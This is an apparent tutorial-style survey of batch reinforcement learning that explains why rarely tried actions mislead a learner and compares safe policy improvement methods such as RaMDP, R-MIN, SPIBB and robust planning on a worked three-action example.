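# Uncertainty estimates for state-action pairs in batch reinforcement learning, and their effect on safe policy improvement

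## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset, and why rarely tried actions mislead it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Normally the algorithm acts, observes the result and acts again, so it can correct a wrong estimate with a few more tries. In batch (or offline) reinforcement learning, it must instead derive a new rule for acting from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, without further contact with the environment. This setting suits problems where trial and error is dangerous, costly or slow. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of controlling gas turbines. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites crop management and clinical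 tests, where years can pass before anyone knows how a treatment turned out.

An existing controller, program or practitioner usually collected the data, choosing some actions thousands of times and others only twice. The estimated value of an action tried twice can be badly wrong. A learner that treats all its estimates as equally reliable tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, and the new policy may then perform worse than the old one. To avoid this, the learner needs an uncertainty estimate for each state-action pair (each action considered in each state), which indicates how far the estimated value may be from the true one.

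### The decision process and its estimate

Most of the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, an average reward R(s,a) for that action, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy π is a rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability with which it chooses a in s. The rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that follow add up to the return:

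G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.95, the value in the tabular experiments of Laroche and colleagues, a reward 14 steps ahead counts slightly less than half as much as an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 20 here.

The action value is the average return after a particular first move:

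Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Here E stands for the average over everything random in the process. Averaging the action values with the policy's own probabilities gives the value of the state, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), and the value of the starting state is the policy's performance, which many authors write ρ(π). Action values at neighbouring steps hang together through the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

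Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Anyone who knows P and R can compute the best policy from this relation without collecting any data.

In the batch setting nobody knows P and R. The learner has a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of transitions in the dataset that begin with action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) counts those among them that ended in s′. Observed frequencies and averages then replace the unknown quantities:

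P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

R̂(s,a) = (sum of the rewards observed after a in s) / N(s,a)

Together these make up the estimated model, or maximum-likelihood model. For a pair with a count of zero, both formulas divide by zero, so the programmer has to set the estimates by convention. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) spreads the probability evenly over all states.

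The obvious next step is to compute the best policy for the estimated model as if it were the real environment. Laroche and colleagues call this procedure Basic RL. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare call it naive in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), and they also count most deep reinforcement learning methods as naive when the dataset is fixed. The estimated model records the ratio N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a) but not the count N(s,a), so a frequency of 1.0 from four observations looks the same as one from four thousand.

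### Three actions and 500 records

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has a single state and no future, so that γ = 0. Statisticians know it as the multi-armed bandit. Each attempt ends in success, with return 1, or failure, with return 0, and the action value is simply the success rate. Suppose the baseline policy, the existing policy that the new one must improve on, collected 500 records of three actions:

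| Action | Baseline probability | Visit count | Successes | Observed rate | True rate | Spread of a single outcome | Typical error of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 450 | 270 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.09 | 46 | 30 | 0.652 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The baseline is worth 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.09 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.6035. The naive learner always plays C because C has the highest observed success rate, 1.000. Its policy is worth 0.50, which is 0.1035 below the baseline, although the estimated model predicted a success every time. Always playing B would have improved on the baseline by 0.0465.

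Always choosing the most frequent action does not solve the problem, because A alone is worth 0.60, slightly less than the baseline's mixture. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that the error of this rule shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset when the best action makes up more than half of the data, and that the rule can fail completely when it does not. Here the best action, B, makes up about 9 per cent. A useful method has to accept B based on its 46 records but reject C, which has only four.

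The last two columns of the table keep apart two things that everyday language lumps together as uncertainty. The spread of a single outcome (its standard deviation, √(p(1−p)) for a success rate p) measures randomness in the outcome itself. It would stay the same after a million records, because a fair coin remains unpredictable however well one knows that it is fair. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The typical error of the observed rate measures ignorance about p, or epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data come in: it equals the spread of a single outcome divided by √N. The three actions hardly differ in the first respect. In the second, C is almost eleven times as uncertain as A. A method that penalised actions for erratic outcomes would therefore have next to no reason to prefer B to C. (The errors in the table use the true rates. A real learner does not have those,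 so it must estimate the error as well, from the same few records.)

### Why maximising selects overestimates

Estimates for rarely tried pairs can be far too high or far too low, and the two kinds of error affect the learner's choice differently. Suppose we keep the records of A and B fixed and collect C's four tries again and again. In 5 cases out of 16, C succeeds at most once and looks worse than it is, so the learner passes over it, which does no harm. In 6 cases, C succeeds twice and its estimate is exactly right, so the learner again passes over it. In the remaining 5 cases, C succeeds three or four times, its observed rate beats B's 0.652, and the learner picks it. C's estimate is correct on average over all 16 cases, but it is too high in every case where the learner picks C.

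The effect occurs even when the counts are equal, though unequal counts make it worse. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) gives a simple example in which all actions in a state have a true value of zero, but the estimates scatter around zero, so the largest is positive. With three equally noisy, independent and normally distributed estimates, the largest is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and with ten it is about 1.5 too high. Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximisation bias. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) notes that it also occurs in other fields, including decision analysis and the study of auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

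Buckman and colleagues turned the asymmetry into a theorem about any choice among options. Let f be the true worth of an option and f̂ its estimated worth, and let the learner choose the option with the highest f̂. Then

f(best) − f(chosen) ≤ minₓ { [f(best) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The minimum is small if the estimates do not badly undervalue at least one good option, but the maximum is small only if they do not greatly overvalue any option, so one large overestimate is enough to spoil the guarantee. In the three-action example, both occur at C, where the minimum is 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 and the maximum is 0.50. The bound is their sum, 0.15, which is exactly what the learner loses by playing C instead of B.

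Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Chen and colleagues consider two actions with true mean rewards 1 and 0 and normally distributed noise of variance 1. The dataset contains the good action N−1 times and the bad one once. They show that the naive choice loses at least 0.075 on average for every N from 2 upwards. As N grows, the estimate for the good action approaches 1, but the single record of the bad action still exceeds 1 with probability about 0.16, and the other records cannot correct it. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any dataset size of 500 records or more, there are problems in which the naive choice loses almost 0.3 on average even when the best action is expected to make up at least 90 per cent of the data.

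The number of actions matters as much as how often each was tried. Buckman and colleagues imagine 1,000 actions, of which one succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the rest 1 per cent. The dataset holds 10,000 tries of the good action and one try of each of the others. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once, and at least one of the 999 single tries will almost certainly have succeeded, so the naive learner picks a bad action in all but about 4 datasets in 100,000. They argue that the problem extends beyond states with so many actions, because choosing a policy in a process with many states resembles choosing an action in a process with one, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of those policies, they add, are bad, and the data say little about most of them. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, and it has exceptions.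 On randomly generated processes, Laroche and colleagues found that the naive learner safely improved on a very poor baseline.

When there are several states, the Bellman equation also spreads errors, because it computes the value of a state-action pair from the values of the states that follow. An inflated value at one rarely tried pair therefore inflates the value of every pair that leads to it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as a feedback loop in which overestimates propagate backward. The policy then chooses actions that lead towards the poorly known part of the environment, even in distant states where data are plentiful.

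*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) splits the shortfall of any learned policy into three terms, separating the loss caused by this selection from the loss that no method can avoid. "Intrinsic uncertainty" is the estimation error along the path of the best policy. That policy does not depend on the data, and a lower bound shows that this term cannot vanish. "Optimisation error" is the loss from failing to maximise the estimates fully. "Spurious correlation" is the estimation error along the path of the learned policy. It is so named because the same records produced both the errors and the policy, so the policy tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. In the three-action example, the error is 0.002 on the best action, B, and 0.50 on the chosen action, C.

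*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies rules for one-state problems that add a margin of uncertainty to each estimate (optimism), subtract one (pessimism) or leave the estimate alone. It shows that all of these rules are optimal when judged by their worst case. This is consistent with the failures above, because the worst case ranges over all problems, including those in which the rarely tried action is the best and the cautious rule does worse. Pessimism does better overall only under a criterion that accounts for how hard the best value is to predict, such as the one the paper proposes. Comparison with a baseline also favours pessimism, since a baseline that collected the data has, by construction, covered the actions it usually takes.

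A second objection comes from Bayesian statistics, where one starts from a prior, a distribution over the environments one thinks possible, and updates it with the data. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the action with the highest average reward after updating gives the smallest expected loss, so a pessimistic rule can't do better on average. Maximising is therefore not wrong in itself, provided one maximises the right quantity, but that is a demanding condition. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, C's estimate drops from 1 to 5/6 and is still the highest of the three. The proof also concerns the average over many environments drawn from the prior, so it doesn't guarantee a small loss for someone who owns a single gas turbine.

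### What "safe" means

Safe policy improvement puts the owner's demand into a formula. Let π_b be the baseline and π the new policy, and measure the performance ρ of both in the true environment. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the largest loss tolerated, and δ is the accepted probability of a greater loss. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ζ is slack, so a policy can meet the condition without improving performance. The probability in this condition is over the random sampling of the dataset. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian variant that treats the dataset as fixed and takes the probability over the environments that could have produced it.

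With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 in the three-action example, playing C scores 0.1035 less than the baseline, which exceeds the tolerated loss. With A's and B's records held fixed, the naive learner plays C in 5 datasets out of 16, or 31 per cent, far above the permitted 5 per cent. The average over datasets barely shows this failure. The naive learner scores 0.50 in those datasets and 0.65 in the rest, for an average of 0.6031, almost level with the baseline's 0.6035.

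For this reason experimenters measure the bad runs separately, usually with the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of repeated runs. In the example it is 0.50. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tabular experiments 100,000 times, each time generating a dataset, training a policy on it and computing the policy's true performance, so their 1%-CVaR averages the worst 1,000 runs. On a grid of 25 states with four actions each, the naive learner beat the baseline on average but still produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. They attribute these policies to state-action pairs that occurred only once or twice in the data because the baseline seldom took those actions. In support of this explanation, the naive learner became safe with 100 trajectories when a uniformly random policy collected the data instead.

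In this literature, calling a new policy "safe" means only that it is not appreciably worse than the previous one. Scholl and colleagues call safety an overloaded term, since other authors use it for protection against unlucky outcomes in a known environment, or for exploring without accidents. Galesloot and colleagues point out that a guarantee relative to the baseline assumes that the baseline is acceptable. If the baseline enters a harmful state once a week, a new policy that does the same can pass the test. To keep a policy out of such states, they add a shield that removes actions with too high a probability of leading there. The shield requires a list of unsafe states, which the dataset does not contain.

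### Three uses of "bootstrap"

The literature uses the word "bootstrap" for three unrelated operations. One is the statistical bootstrap, introduced by Bradley Efron, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate by randomly drawing new datasets from the original, with replacement, and recomputing the estimate on each to see how much it varies. Another is baseline bootstrapping, Laroche and colleagues' term for copying the baseline's action probabilities at state-action pairs with too few records. Baseline bootstrapping doesn't resample the data or measure uncertainty, so another method must first identify the uncertain pairs.

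In the oldest use of the term within reinforcement learning, an algorithm "bootstraps" when it updates one estimated value towards a target that contains other estimated values. Q-learning, the classical example, moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). The maximum can select overestimated values, which the update then passes on to other estimates. The neural-network version of Laroche and colleagues' method keeps the Q-learning target but takes the maximum only over actions with enough records, and weights the remaining actions by the baseline's probabilities. The update therefore bootstraps from both other estimated values and the baseline, without resampling the records.

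## Three ways a learner can use an uncertainty estimate

An error function e(s,a) gives each state-action pair a number intended to bound the error in the learner's estimates for that pair. The simplest one, 1/√N(s,a), shrinks with the visit count at the same rate as the typical error of an average. The learner can subtract this number from the value of doubtful actions, use it to limit how far the new policy departs from the baseline, or plan for the worst environment consistent with the error bounds. From the same 500 records of the three-action example, these methods produce policies with values from 0.58 to 0.65, some worse than the baseline's 0.6035 and some better.

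Most of the algorithms are variants of policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the current policy's action values in the estimated model by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Policy improvement then shifts probability in each state towards the actions with the highest values. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into those that lower the values of uncertain actions and those that restrict the set of policies the learner may choose from. The first group usually changes the evaluation step and the second the improvement step. The paper counts planning for the worst environment as a restriction, though it works by lowering values and could equally be grouped with the penalties.

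### Lowering the value of uncertain pairs

The reward-adjusted Markov decision process, or RaMDP, leaves the estimated transition probabilities alone and reduces the reward:

R̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a)

The constant κ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The learner then solves the adjusted process as if it were the real one. The Bellman equation carries the reduced reward back to earlier states, so every uncertain pair a policy may visit lowers the policy's adjusted value. This value is the policy's estimated value minus the expected discounted sum of the penalties on the pairs it visits.

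This short formula is Laroche and colleagues' version of a penalty that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) derived from an error bound in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. Their penalty is γR_max/(1−γ) × e(s,a), where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward and e(s,a) bounds the total error in the transition probabilities. The error is multiplied by γR_max/(1−γ) because a misjudged transition leads to the wrong state, no state is worth more than R_max/(1−γ), and that value is discounted by γ since it arrives one step later. Petrik and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a policy's adjusted performance never exceeds its true performance as long as e is a valid bound. They adopt the new policy only if its adjusted performance beats the best performance the baseline could have in any environment consistent with e. They concede that the penalty can be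 far too severe, because it assumes that a state with the highest possible value is always one step away.

Most users of RaMDP tune κ by trial instead, so the proof no longer applies. On the grid of 25 states and four actions, Laroche and colleagues settled on κ = 0.003. Petrik and colleagues' error bound, with a failure probability of 5 per cent, would put κ at about 134 there, roughly 45,000 times as large. A good κ for one problem also doesn't carry over to the next, because κ is measured in units of reward. Scholl and colleagues used 0.05 on one benchmark and 2 on another.

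R-MIN replaces the gradual penalty with a floor. Scholl and colleagues obtained it by inverting R-MAX, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that assigns the highest possible value to every rarely tried pair so that the learner goes and tries it. R-MIN assigns the lowest possible value instead:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)  if N(s,a) > N∧

Q(s,a) = R_min/(1−γ)  if N(s,a) ≤ N∧

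R_min is the smallest possible reward and N∧ is the count threshold. A process that gave a reward of R_min at every step would return exactly R_min/(1−γ), so this is the highest lower bound that is certain to hold without further knowledge of the environment. Scholl and colleagues stress that policy evaluation has to apply this bound in every round, not once at the end. Suppose an action gives no reward itself but always leads to a state whose only action has an estimated value of 10, based on only two records. With γ = 0.95 and R_min = 0, applying the bound only at the end would leave the first action with a value of 9.5. Applying it in every round reduces that value to 0.

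Neither formula takes the baseline into account, so a rule meant to be cautious can take large risks. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the data show eight successes in nine tries of the first and two successes in twelve tries of the second. With N∧ = 10, R-MIN sets the first action's value to the floor and gives all the probability to the second, even though it succeeded far less often. The floor protects the learner from overestimates but not from abandoning something the baseline does well. RaMDP is less abrupt, but it can also move the policy away from a good baseline action merely because the situation seldom arises.

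### Copying the baseline where records are few

SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, uses the uncertainty estimate to decide where the policy may change at all. Laroche and colleagues begin with an ambitious goal: among all policies that lose at most ζ to the baseline in every environment consistent with e, find the one that performs best in the estimated model. Solving this exactly takes too long, so they replace the condition with a simple rule: baseline bootstrapping at every pair with fewer than N∧ records. (Scholl and colleagues also treat a pair with exactly N∧ records as uncertain.)

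The strict version of the algorithm is called Πb-SPIBB, after the set Πb of policies that obey the rule. It evaluates policies in the ordinary way and changes only the improvement step, which runs as follows in each state:

1. Set the new probability of every action to zero.
2. For each action with fewer than N∧ records, copy the baseline's probability.
3. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest estimated value.
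4. Give that action the sum of the baseline's probabilities for all the actions that have enough records.

The algorithm then evaluates the new policy and repeats the step until nothing changes. Laroche and colleagues prove that it arrives at the best policy in Πb, judged by the estimated model. They illustrate the step with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough records? | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
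|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL would always take action 4. Πb-SPIBB leaves the probabilities of actions 1 and 4 unchanged and moves action 2's probability of 0.4 to action 3, which raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 to 3.0.

In a single state, copying the baseline on uncertain actions is safe because both policies take those actions equally often, so any error in their estimated values cancels when the policies are compared. With several states, the new policy may reach an uncertain pair more often than the baseline did. The proof therefore treats a well-recorded action, together with any uncertain actions the baseline takes straight after it, as one unit. Every record of the first action also includes what followed, so the learner has as many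 records of the whole unit as of its first action and needs no separate estimates for the uncertain pairs. This works only if the baseline itself collected the data. With probability 1−δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most a margin that shrinks as 1/√N∧, but the margin becomes useful only at thresholds far above those in the experiments.

The relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, lets the new policy take an uncertain action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. Its improvement step goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. It gives each uncertain action its baseline probability until it reaches an action with enough records, which receives all the remaining probability. In the table, action 1 comes last and gets nothing, and the estimated value of the state rises to 3.2. If every action in a state is uncertain, both versions return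 the baseline policy for that state.

The relaxation loses the safety proof because the learner drops action 1 based on an estimate it has classified as unreliable. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless found the relaxed version safer than the strict one in most of their experiments. They explain that a baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes is more likely to be bad, and dropping it usually does no harm. This reasoning fails when a random policy collected the data, and in that case the strict version did slightly better. They add that someone who plans to collect more data later may want to keep taking the uncertain actions to learn about them.

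Both versions require the baseline's action probabilities. Laroche and colleagues consider this assumption natural, since the purpose is to improve an existing policy. The assumption suits a software controller better than a hospital, where nobody has recorded how likely doctors are to choose each treatment.

### A budget instead of a threshold

With a threshold of 10, an action with nine records may not gain any probability and an action with ten may gain all of it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this sharp boundary with a budget. Under their method, Soft-SPIBB, the policy may change at any pair, but in every state the changes, weighted by the error function, must satisfy

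Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Moving probability to or from a poorly known action uses a lot of the budget, while moving it between well-known actions uses little. The method copies the baseline when the budget ε is 0 and becomes Basic RL when the budget is unlimited.

When e bounds the errors of the action values, the sum on the left-hand side of the condition bounds how much the learner can overestimate the gain from changing the policy in one state. Each action adds at most its error bound times the change in its probability. The budget therefore limits the overestimate, but it doesn't require an actual gain.

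Nadjahi and colleagues offer two ways to find the best policy within the budget. The exact one replaces each absolute value with an auxiliary variable, which turns the improvement step into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with standard solution methods. The faster, approximate one takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value, call it a⁻, and gives it to the action with the largest ratio

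[Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a⁻)] / e(s,a)

which is the gain per unit of error. It then moves on to the next worst action, until the budget runs out or the worst remaining action is also the best. Because the approximate version can cycle between policies without settling, it keeps a new policy in a state only if the estimated value there does not fall.

Πb-SPIBB is the special case of the soft method in which the error is infinite at every uncertain pair and ε/2 everywhere else. Any change in probability at an uncertain pair then exceeds the budget, while the changes at the other pairs add up to at most 2 and so always stay within it. The soft method's protection therefore depends heavily on the error function. The infinite error gives SPIBB its hard boundary, and a function that grows only as 1/√N protects much less. The soft method's original safety proof also relies on an assumption that Scholl and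 colleagues showed to be false in general.

The budget charges as much for giving up an uncertain action as for taking it up. Scholl and colleagues' Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB drops the first charge, following the idea of Π≤b-SPIBB:

Σₐ e(s,a) max{0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)} ≤ ε

This version counts only added probability toward the budget ε. Every shift in probability therefore uses less of the budget, so the same ε permits larger changes, and Scholl and colleagues gave this version half the original's budget in their experiments. Like Π≤b-SPIBB, it has no safety proof.

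### Planning for the worst model

Robust planning keeps every environment that the error function has not ruled out. Laroche and colleagues write this set as Ξ and admit a model to it if, for every pair,

Σₛ′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ e(s,a)  and  |R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)| ≤ e(s,a) R_max

The robust policy is the one whose worst performance over the set is best:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M)

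The calculation is feasible because each pair's range of error is independent of the others. Each time the planner applies the Bellman equation, it replaces the average value of the next state with the lowest average that the range allows. For transition probabilities, this means moving a probability of e/2 from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose an action leads with equal estimated probability to a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, for an average of 5. If e = 0.4, the least favourable model shifts 0.2 of the probability to the worse state, and the average drops to 3.

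The aim behind this predates the SPIBB literature. The percentile criterion comes from *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010). It looks for the policy with the highest performance that can be guaranteed with a stated probability when the parameters of the process are uncertain. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) instead uses the observed history to derive a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then computes the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. The policy performs at least this well whenever the region contains the true parameters, so its worst-case performance is a guarantee that holds with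 the chosen probability. This guarantee is usually lower than the percentile criterion would allow, because the worst case assumes unfavorable parameters at every state-action pair at once.

Robust planning is also a more exact form of the reward penalty. Petrik and colleagues prove that a policy's worst performance over the set is never below its performance under their original RaMDP penalty. The penalty assumes that every error reduces the return by the largest conceivable amount, while the robust planner computes how much the error can reduce it given the states that actually follow. Like the penalties, however, robust planning has an objective that does not include the baseline, which is a weakness. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, the robust policy stayed in the middle, where the data were densest, and never went to the goal.

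### Comparing the two policies in the same model

One way to make robust planning safe relative to a baseline is to adopt the robust policy only if its worst performance over the uncertainty set exceeds the baseline's best. This test is safe, but Petrik and colleagues show with a small example that it can reject a policy that is better than the baseline under every model in the set. Their process has two states. In the first, everything is known, and the baseline takes an action with reward 0 when another has reward 1. In the second, the baseline takes the best action, but the outcome is uncertain and adds either 10 or −10 to the return. The best policy corrects the mistake in the first state and copies the baseline in the second. The test rejects it because its worst performance is −9 and the baseline's best is 10. But both policies take the same action in the second state, so the same outcome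 affects both. Their returns are 11 and 10 if the outcome is good, and −9 and −10 if it is bad, so the best policy is ahead by 1 in both cases.

The test goes wrong by judging the two policies in different environments. With a large enough error function, even the baseline fails it when compared with itself. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the policies within each model and only then take the worst case:

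max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

This is called minimising the robust baseline regret. The solution's worst-case improvement over the baseline can't be negative, because the baseline is itself a candidate and scores zero. So whenever the true environment lies in the set, the solution is at least as good as the baseline.

The best solution may have to randomise between actions. In another of their examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first of two possible environments and equals it in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability gains ½ on average in both environments.

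The better comparison is harder to compute. In ordinary robust planning, the worst-case model only has to lower one policy's return, so the planner can treat each pair separately. Here a single model has to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, and a change at one pair can do both or neither. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is given and only its worst case has to be found. The problem becomes tractable when the consequences of the baseline's actions are known exactly, because the baseline's performance is then a fixed number and ordinary robust planning suffices. Their approximate algorithm assumes this by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes.

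That assumption is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, which is the case they study. Laroche and colleagues object that a randomised baseline may sometimes take every action. Setting all those errors to zero then leaves no uncertainty, and the algorithm reduces to Basic RL. In the three-action example, it would treat the four records of C as fully reliable because the baseline plays C one time in a hundred. SPIBB adopts the aim of the regret objective, which is to improve on the baseline where the data allow it and otherwise keep the baseline, but uses a rule that takes very little computation.

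*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of robust planning that drops the baseline. It uses neural networks, for which nobody can list the pairs and their counts. Its set of possible environments is an ensemble of transition models trained on the same data. Each update uses whichever model gives the lowest value for the pair in question. The models agree where data are plentiful, so the choice hardly matters there, but they differ where data are scarce, which lowers the value. Lin and colleagues describe the method as avoiding explicit uncertainty estimates, though the disagreement between the models serves the same purpose as an error function.

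Solving the full problem would mean finding the worst model anew for every candidate policy. To avoid that, they add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The value of what follows a pair then becomes

min over models p of Eₚ[ α log E_μ[ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α) ] ]

The expression inside the outer brackets is a softened maximum, close to the highest action value in the next state when α is small and to the average under μ when α is large. Each round's new policy becomes the reference for the next round. Lin and colleagues prove that the values converge and that worst-case performance over the set never falls from one round to the next. The theorem covers only the algorithm's successive policies, not the policy that collected the data. The worst case is also limited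 to the models in the ensemble, which may not include one close to the true model.

### The three actions under each method

With e = 1/√N, the error estimates in the three-action example are 0.047 for A, 0.147 for B and 0.500 for C, about twice the typical error of each observed rate. They bound the actual errors in this dataset. The results for both soft methods come from solving their constrained problem exactly.

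| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | True performance | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.6035 | – |
| Basic RL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5000 | −0.1035 |
| RaMDP, κ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6000 | −0.0035 |
| Robust planning, no test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6000 | −0.0035 |
| Robust planning with test | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.6035 | 0 |
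| Robust baseline regret | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.6035 | 0 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 0.717 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.5852 | −0.0183 |
| Lower-constrained version, ε = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.5835 | −0.0200 |
| R-MIN, N∧ = 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6500 | +0.0465 |
| Πb-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.6485 | +0.0450 |

RaMDP scores A at 0.600 − 0.047 = 0.553, B at 0.652 − 0.147 = 0.505 and C at 1.000 − 0.500 = 0.500. It avoids C but chooses A, which is slightly worse than the baseline's mixture. Tuning κ doesn't help, because RaMDP chooses C when κ is below about 0.88 and A when it is above. It never chooses B, because a penalty large enough to lower C's score to A's reduces B's score by 0.089 more than A's, and B's observed lead over A is only 0.052.

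Robust planning gives the same answer here, because in a one-step problem only the reward estimates can be wrong, and the worst admissible reward is the observed one minus e. Its test then compares A's worst case of 0.553 with the baseline's best case of 0.664 and keeps the baseline. The regret objective also keeps the baseline. Shifting from A to B would lose in an admissible model where B succeeds at a rate of 0.505 and A at 0.647, and every other shift also loses in some admissible model. The learner does no worse than the baseline but misses an available improvement.

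Soft-SPIBB does worse than the baseline although it stays within its budget. Moving probability from A to B has an estimated gain of 0.052 per unit and uses 0.047 + 0.147 = 0.195 of the budget, a ratio of 0.27. Moving it from A to C has an estimated gain of 0.400 and uses 0.547, a ratio of 0.73. The whole budget therefore goes to C, whose probability rises by 0.1/0.547 = 0.183. Since C's true value is 0.10 lower than A's, the policy loses 0.018. A smaller budget makes the loss smaller, but no positive ε improves on the baseline with these records. For B to come first, C's error would have to exceed 1.44, almost ten times B's error, but under 1/√N it is only 3.4 times B's. The budget does limit the estimation error as intended, since the estimated gain of 0.073 was too high by 0.091, less than the permitted 0.1. The lower-constrained version doesn't count probability taken away from A against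 the budget, so it can move slightly more to C and loses slightly more.

The methods with a threshold earn more because C's perfect record doesn't lead them to play C more often than the baseline does. R-MIN gives C the value 0 and always plays B. Πb-SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of 0.01 for C, adds A's 0.90 to B's 0.09, and earns 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.6485. Π≤b-SPIBB earns the same, since C's estimated value is higher than B's and the method therefore keeps C's 0.01. If C had succeeded at most twice in its four tries, Π≤b-SPIBB would have dropped it and earned 0.65.

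This success was partly luck. With N∧ = 10, SPIBB treats B as fully known after 46 trials, just as it treats A after 450, and moves 99 per cent of the probability to B based on a lead smaller than B's typical error of 0.070. If B's true rate were 0.50 instead of 0.65, and A's and C's records were unchanged, B would still show more successes per trial than A in about 9 per cent of datasets. In those datasets, SPIBB would switch to B and perform 0.09 worse than the baseline. That loss is nearly twice the tolerated 0.05, and it would occur more often than the permitted 5 per cent.

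## Visit counts and count thresholds

All the methods compared on the three actions measured uncertainty by the visit count alone, either through an error term that shrinks as the count grows, 1/√N(s,a), or through a threshold on the count, N∧. Computing the count takes a single pass through the dataset.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, work out how many records a given precision takes in the simplest case, a coin with an unknown probability of heads. To estimate that probability within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to toss the coin N times, where

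N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

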